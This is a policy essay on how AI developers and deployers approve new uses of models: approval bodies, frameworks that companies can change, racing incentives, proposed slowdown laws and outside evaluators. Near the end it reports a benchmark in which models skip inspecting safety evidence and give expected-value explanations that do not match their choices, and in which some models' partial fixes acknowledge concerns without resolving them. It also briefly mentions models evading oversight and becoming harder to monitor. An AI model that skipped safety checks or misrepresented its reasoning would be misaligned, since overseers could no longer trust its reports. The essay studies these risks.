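A developer can also respond to a failure without learning much from it. Zvi, commenting on OpenAI's long-running model, accepts that iterative development can work if the developer uses it to find the underlying problem. He compares the result of only fixing one symptom after another to a time bomb. By this standard, the network barriers OpenAI added after the September incident repaired only the model's surroundings. Abandoning the affected model and starting a new training run was closer to what Bowman recommends,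 if OpenAI had identified what to change.

Refusing to learn from use also has risks. If OpenAI had never let staff use its long-running model, it might not have learned of the weaknesses in its tests until it had a later, more dangerous model. The most useful early stages are those in which the developer can learn from a failure without harming outsiders, such as internal work on copies of real data. For ordinary mistakes, such as bad code that an engineer can discard, gradual release is probably the best way to find what the tests missed.

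Bowman limits his proposal to systems not far beyond human ability. Past that point, he expects that existing alignment methods may stop working and that models may get around the checks in ways no human tester would have thought of. Passing every gate would then be weaker evidence that a model is safe. Bowman hopes that earlier, well-aligned systems will by then be doing much of the safety research. That would give developers better options, but only if the gates had worked for those earlier systems.

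## Who approves the decision, and what binds them

An approval step is useful only if someone has the authority to refuse and is willing to do so. At the leading AI companies, that person usually works for the business that wants to extend the system's use. Outsiders can demand explanations, and laws increasingly require them, but few outside checks can stop a company from going ahead.

### Who decides at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

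Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company first reviews one report on what a model can do and another on how well its safeguards work. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more tests or propose stricter conditions. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

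The advisory group has little power. The leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can decide without it, so the group cannot "filibuster". This arrangement makes it clear who is responsible and prevents a slow committee from delaying an urgent step such as withdrawing a model. But the person who accepts the risk also answers for the company's revenue. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, which makes it harder for the leadership to overrule the group quietly. The vetoes in OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 are much stronger, but they apply only to training runs.

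The framework covers some extensions of use as well as new models. OpenAI has to review an existing model again if a significant change in deployment, such as a major new feature, means the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply. In doubtful cases, the advisory group decides whether the framework covers the change. However, the framework deals only with severe harm, mainly from biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. Extending a coding agent's runs from half an hour to two days might need a review if it made the agent better at hacking, but not if the only danger was that the agent would delete one customer's database.

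At Anthropic, the policy in force in 2025 left the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy. According to GovAI, the 2026 version also requires approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if Anthropic goes ahead partly because other companies' models already pose similar risks. The trust consists of outsiders who have no financial stake in the company and help choose its directors. Since April 2026, according to Anthropic's list of changes, the trust can also request an outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers.

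These powers make the trust a more independent check than OpenAI's advisory group. But Anthropic needs the special approval only when it admits that it is relying on a comparison with its competitors. If it judges the risk to be low in absolute terms, it doesn't need that approval, so the strength of the check depends heavily on who makes that judgement.

Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 left approval to internal governance bodies, with three company councils as examples, but did not specify which body would make the final decision. A company can reasonably reorganise its committees without telling the public, but outsiders then cannot hold a particular person responsible for a bad decision.

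### What a deployer has to judge for itself

A business that buys access to a model must make its own decision about how to use it, and the developer's approval covers only part of that decision. If a customer's agent destroys records worth \$10 million, the loss could ruin the customer, but it is 1% of the \$1 billion of damage named in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

The deployer also knows things the developer doesn't, such as which records the agent can reach, which mistakes staff would notice and how much of the work is unlike anything in the published tests. It should therefore run its own tests with its own tools and instructions, as hospitals should test a sepsis model on their own patients. It would learn more about its own use of the agent from even 300 varied tasks than from a developer's general benchmark.

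The business should also find out which of the developer's safeguards will still operate in its product, and ask for notice before the developer changes the model or relaxes a safeguard. Someone other than the manager whose project depends on the agent should approve its use. A small firm will find this difficult because it may lack both the staff and the bargaining power to get answers. It would then be sensible to give the agent less access and keep its actions easy to undo.

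### Commitments that companies can change

The people who approve a decision have to follow their company's framework, but the company can rewrite it. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a pledge to pause if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. But the May 2025 version allowed Anthropic to respond to missing safeguards by promptly reducing the risk to "acceptable levels" until the required ones were ready.

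Version 3.0 dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if only careful developers paused. In place of the pledge, the company offers more explanation of its decisions and more outside review.

Anthropic's reasoning, though plausible, weakens the policy exactly when people most need it. A promise to wait is most valuable when several companies are close together and each is tempted to release early, because a company with a comfortable lead gives up little by waiting. GovAI's fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse is also reasonable, since any of them could make the same argument equally well.

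OpenAI's clause on less careful competitors gives it similar freedom, but OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that a competitor has made such a release before it reduces its own safeguards. OpenAI reasons that the release raises the risk for everyone and limits how much its own safeguards can achieve. This makes sense for some kinds of misuse, because if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, a filter that blocks them at OpenAI mostly inconveniences legitimate users.

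The reasoning is much less convincing for a model that misbehaves on its own. A competitor's badly controlled agent doesn't make OpenAI's agents less likely to break into another company's systems, so OpenAI's monitoring remains just as useful. The clause doesn't make this distinction, but it forbids any reduction that would meaningfully increase the overall risk, so a careful advisory group could reach the same conclusion.

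OpenAI's strictest rule also leaves the company a lot of discretion. For a model at the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which OpenAI writes itself. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached this level. But it did not announce a rewrite until August 2026, the same month it found that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level.

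### The argument from competition

The main argument for leaving companies this freedom is that a developer that waits for evidence may fall behind one that doesn't. Suppose two companies have similar models, and each can release now or spend three months testing. The table gives invented figures for one company's profit, in billions of dollars, after the cost of accidents. The same figures apply to the other company.

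| | Competitor waits | Competitor releases |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | 6 | 2 |
| Company releases | 9 | 4 |

The company earns more by releasing, whatever the competitor does. The competitor reasons in the same way, so both release and earn \$4 billion each, although each would have earned \$6 billion if both had waited. Good intentions may not prevent this, because a company that waits alone earns only \$2 billion and has less influence over what happens next.

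An outside rule could change the result. If a company that releases without evidence has to pay more than \$3 billion, releasing earns less than waiting in both columns. A fine of \$1 million would make no difference. Liability for accidents could have the same effect as a large fine, if the careless company really had to pay for the harm. Liability would work less well for a catastrophe, since no company can pay more than it owns.

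The argument depends on how much a delay would cost, which companies have an interest in exaggerating. The limited evidence from 2026 is mixed. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". On the same day, Anthropic announced a delay of its own, and its shares rose by 15.9%, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's trading is weak evidence about the delay, especially as Anthropic had been on the stock market for less than two weeks, but investors clearly didn't regard it as ruinous.

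A second difficulty is that a company can always point to a less careful one. Anthropic raised the idea of a joint slowdown in June 2026, but argued that it would work only if all the leading companies took part and could credibly show that they had slowed. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who did not think this was a genuine call to slow down. A company does risk little by making such a call when nobody can yet meet the conditions. If it wants to be believed, it has to slow down somewhat before the others agree to.

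### Anthropic's delay and Amodei's proposals

Anthropic took a step of this kind in November. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He warned that commercial incentives could cause "a race to the bottom". On 30 November, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had already postponed the next model's *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data.

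The delay is at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wants the time to protect the model's weights against theft and to improve its alignment. No incident prompted the decision. WPXI reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

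Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay uses up nearly half of a three-month lead. Amodei thinks US companies usually lead Chinese ones by at most six to twelve months, and the delay would use up between about an eighth and a quarter of that. METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. At that speed, losing six weeks of work sets the company back about as far as losing twelve weeks would have a year earlier.

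However, Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that this will make up for some of the delay, though by no means all. It also reports that dozens of engineers have moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees to follow. These moves may matter more than the pause itself, because a pause doesn't make a model safer unless people use the time to work on safety.

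The delay is a good example of requiring evidence before a new stage. Its weakness is that Anthropic alone decides what counts as satisfactory progress. If pretraining starts in January, outsiders will need to know which improvements the company was waiting for and whether it made them.

Amodei doesn't expect other companies to follow voluntarily, so he proposes a law with five parts. Companies would have to assess risks before each new training run, before internal use, and before release. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models and could block a dangerous release. Evaluators would work inside the companies. The law would limit the speed of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build their own successors. The government could also block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

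The speed limit would be a waiting period before a new model could take part in research on the next one. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, with an exemption for safety work, and Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. If a company finished a new model every 120 days, the newest model could work on its successor for 106 of those days under Anthropic's rule, but only 30 under a 90-day rule. The wait would give researchers more time to study each model before relying on it, although the company could keep using older models in the meantime.

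Such a law would counter the argument from competition, because a careful company's competitors would have to wait too. Amodei also wants the law to set a minimum that individual states can exceed, and opposes any weakening of companies' liability for harm.

Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of this but doubts that the first two parts would have "teeth". A company could write a risk assessment that meets the legal requirements and reveals little. He points out that Anthropic already has one framework for a Californian law and a separate one of its own. He also objects that Amodei asserts powerful AI can be built safely and promises to stop if that proves wrong, but doesn't explain how Anthropic would find out. This criticism is fair, since Anthropic asks others to show their evidence.

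### OpenAI's proposal

Altman and Brockman published their statement a few hours after Amodei's. They propose limits, changing over time, on how far the intelligence of AI systems may exceed that of people, and want companies to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI argues that shared standards are needed to keep progress from putting more cautious developers at a disadvantage. This is close to the last part of Amodei's plan.

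The two proposals differ most in how they would measure capability. Altman and Brockman suggest *perplexity*, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the $i$-th word (or part of a word) that actually comes next in a text of $N$ words, its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. A lower perplexity is better. The measure is precise, easy to compute, and harder to dispute than a panel's opinion on whether a model can do research. OpenAI has published its own progress on this measure as a first step.

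Perplexity has serious limits as a basis for approval. The result depends on the text, so companies would have to agree on test text that none of their models had seen in training, and on how to divide it into words. More importantly, a model's perplexity stays the same when somebody connects it to the internet or lets it run for two days. A perplexity threshold could therefore trigger a review of a new model, but would miss the many cases in which an old model is used for new tasks.

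For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman want the test to focus on monitorability, because models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable. This is a good choice given the results for GPT-6 Astra, and a demanding one for OpenAI. But the statement does not specify how well a monitor must perform or who would decide.

### Those who oppose a common slowdown

Some people in the industry think these proposals are more dangerous than the problem. Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, who objects that everything would depend on the regulator. He argues that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. He also expects the largest companies to write rules that only they could afford to follow, which would keep out competitors.

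The first objection is serious, because a single agency that can stop any training run could abuse its power, or be too timid or too badly informed to use it well. Having several licensed testers, published reasons for decisions and a right of appeal would reduce the danger. The objection is also stronger against letting an agency block models than against requiring that models be tested.

The second is less convincing for the waiting period, which would slow the companies with the most capable models and help those behind them to catch up. Expensive audits could still favour large companies if the law applied to everyone. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) proposes on OpenAI's behalf that federal safety rules cover only the few well-funded companies at the frontier. That would spare small firms the expense, though OpenAI has an interest in how the rules turn out.

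Other critics point to companies that aren't slowing down. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and one of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, said in September that the company was seeing "early signs" of recursive self-improvement. Opponents of a slowdown argue that restraint only lets someone else take the lead, while Amodei sees this as a reason to make the rules compulsory. Both sides agree that one company's restraint achieves little if its competitors carry on, but they disagree about whether a government could be trusted to restrain them all.

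### What outside checks can compel

For someone deciding whether to extend a system's use, the important question about any outside check is whether it requires evidence beforehand.

| Check | What it requires | Evidence before a use is extended? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Access to staff and internal systems, under an agreement with the company | No, they can examine and publish but not refuse approval |
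| White House accord, September 2026 | A promise to work with outside auditors or evaluators | No, and nobody can enforce it in court |
| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework, reports on models and reports of serious incidents | Mainly disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar disclosure and incident reports | Mainly disclosure |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Outside audits | Only if the standard that auditors apply demands it |
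| EU AI Act and its code of practice | An assessment of severe risks and a written reason for accepting them | Yes, for the most capable models and the gravest risks |

The outside evaluators working at Anthropic have unusual freedom. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company had begun giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it lets outsiders see the information and publish their conclusions. Six people from METR have company laptops, office space and internal tools. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they can publish without approval, subject to limited redactions to protect information such as customer data and details of the models'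 design.

METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Most other evaluators have weaker rights. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic gives evaluators one of three levels of access, and those at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, need permission to publish.

Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators station in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he argues that six people can't audit a frontier company and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. Large banks have teams of examiners, who also have a regulator's legal powers, whereas METR can only publish.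 Publishing can still be effective, since a company may hesitate to extend a use if it knows an unfavourable report will follow. Zvi adds that the companies have not given all the access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

The White House accord extends the idea of outside evaluation to Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. It is voluntary, so a company that breaks its promise risks only embarrassment.

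SB 53 goes further because a company can be fined for breaking it. Each company writes its own framework, which it must publish and follow. The law doesn't set a level of acceptable risk, and a vague framework is easier to follow than a precise one. The maximum fine is \$1 million per violation, which a company with annual sales of \$50 billion takes in about every ten minutes. The fine alone is unlikely to outweigh the advantage of an early release, although the publicity and the threat of lawsuits might.

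An audit law such as SB 315 makes it harder for a developer to falsely claim that it followed its framework. But if the auditor only checks whether the developer followed its own rules, a developer with weak rules can pass. The audit is much more useful if the rules include a number the auditor can check, such as a maximum failure rate.

The EU's rules come closest to requiring a safety case. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce severe risks. The Act's code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover, or \$1.5 billion for the company in the example.

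OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* requires the company to write down why a model's remaining risks are acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. If the risks are too high, the company won't deploy the model without further safeguards. It must also update its report if there are reasonable grounds to think that the reasoning has been seriously undermined, for example by further training or by a use of the model that materially increases the risk.

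This is the right kind of rule for extending a system's use, because the developer must state in advance what would invalidate its approval. But OpenAI still makes the judgement, and its framework covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model evades oversight. The rule also applies only to very large harms. None of these checks would require a business to produce evidence before it lets an agent issue larger refunds or edit more of its records, unless another law covers that work.

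Companies say they want stronger rules. Lehane calls for mandatory federal requirements and acknowledges that frontier companies now largely set their own. OpenAI supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and also wants a rule requiring companies to notify any organisation whose security their models breach during development. Such a rule would help the victims and reveal failures to everyone else, but it would apply only after the harm had occurred.

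### When an AI system makes the decision

Companies may also delegate some approvals to AI systems. An agent that updates a hospital's software, for example, might have to decide whether to read a safety report before it installs a new version. Most safety tests give a model the relevant facts and examine what it does with them, so a model could do well on all of them and still cause harm because it never looked for the facts.

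*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tests its title question with a benchmark called SAFE. Models had to decide whether to launch a system in healthcare, financial fraud, content moderation, cybersecurity or drug discovery. They could inspect the safety evidence first or launch at once. If they inspected it, they learned what was wrong and could cancel the launch, go ahead or fix part of the problem. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and a cancelled launch scored 0. Tafveez created 900 situations by varying the chance of a problem, its severity, the cost of inspecting and the form of the evidence, and ran each situation five times per model.

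The table shows how often each model inspected the evidence. The last column comes from a separate experiment on 50 situations. Many of these were chosen because the models had been inclined to skip the inspection, so the figures in that column are lower than is typical.

| Model | Overall | Problem would be negligible | Problem would be severe | Inspection costs 60 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
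| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 85% | Nearly 100% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 51% | 98% | 32% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 39% | Nearly 100% | 33% |
| o3 | 48% | 15% | 89% | 18% |

Skipping isn't always a mistake under these rules. Let $q$ be the chance of a problem and $c$ the cost of inspecting, and suppose that a problem always makes the launch fail. A model that skips expects $100(1-q) - 150q$ points. A model that inspects and halts whenever it finds a problem expects $100(1-q) - c$. Inspecting is therefore better if

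$$c < 150q.$$

At a 10% chance of a problem, inspecting is worth up to 15 points, and at 70% it is worth up to 105. Tafveez deducted 0, 10, 30 or 60 points for inspecting. A model that maximized its expected points would inspect at the two lowest deductions when the chance was 10% and at all four when it was 70%, so its inspection rate should rise steeply. The models' actual rate rose by at most 21 percentage points. The models nearly always explained their choices in terms of expected value, but they responded much more to how severe a problem would be than to how likely it was.

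Paying attention to severity makes sense in real work, where the harm from a failure isn't fixed at 150 points. The mismatch between the models' explanations and their behaviour is more worrying, because a reviewer who read an agent's reasons for skipping a check would conclude that it had weighed the probability, when it would often have made the same choice at a different probability.

The experiments also show how incentives can discourage a model from looking. When inspection was free and had no consequences, all four models inspected every time in the 50 situations. When they were told that a finding would oblige them to fix the problem and might delay or cancel the launch, o3's rate fell to 40% and Sonnet's to 90%, while the other two stayed at 100%. When the threat of cancellation was removed but the duty to fix the problem remained, o3's rate rose to 86%. The threat to the launch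 deterred o3, much as it might deter a manager with a deadline. The models were mostly not avoiding the responsibility that comes with knowing about a problem.

Once the models had looked, they usually responded sensibly, and they always halted for problems of medium or high severity. They handled minor problems less well. When GPT-5.5 and o3 chose to fix part of a problem, a monitor classified more than 90% of their explanations as acknowledging the concern without properly resolving it. These classifications were less reliable than others in the study.

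These were simulated choices with points at stake, and a model may behave differently when it controls a real launch. But a company can prevent its agent from skipping a check without knowing exactly how often the agent would do so. The company can run the check automatically, show the agent the result and block the launch until the check is complete. If a decision would extend the agent's own access or let it work longer without supervision, a person should read the evidence and be the one to approve it.
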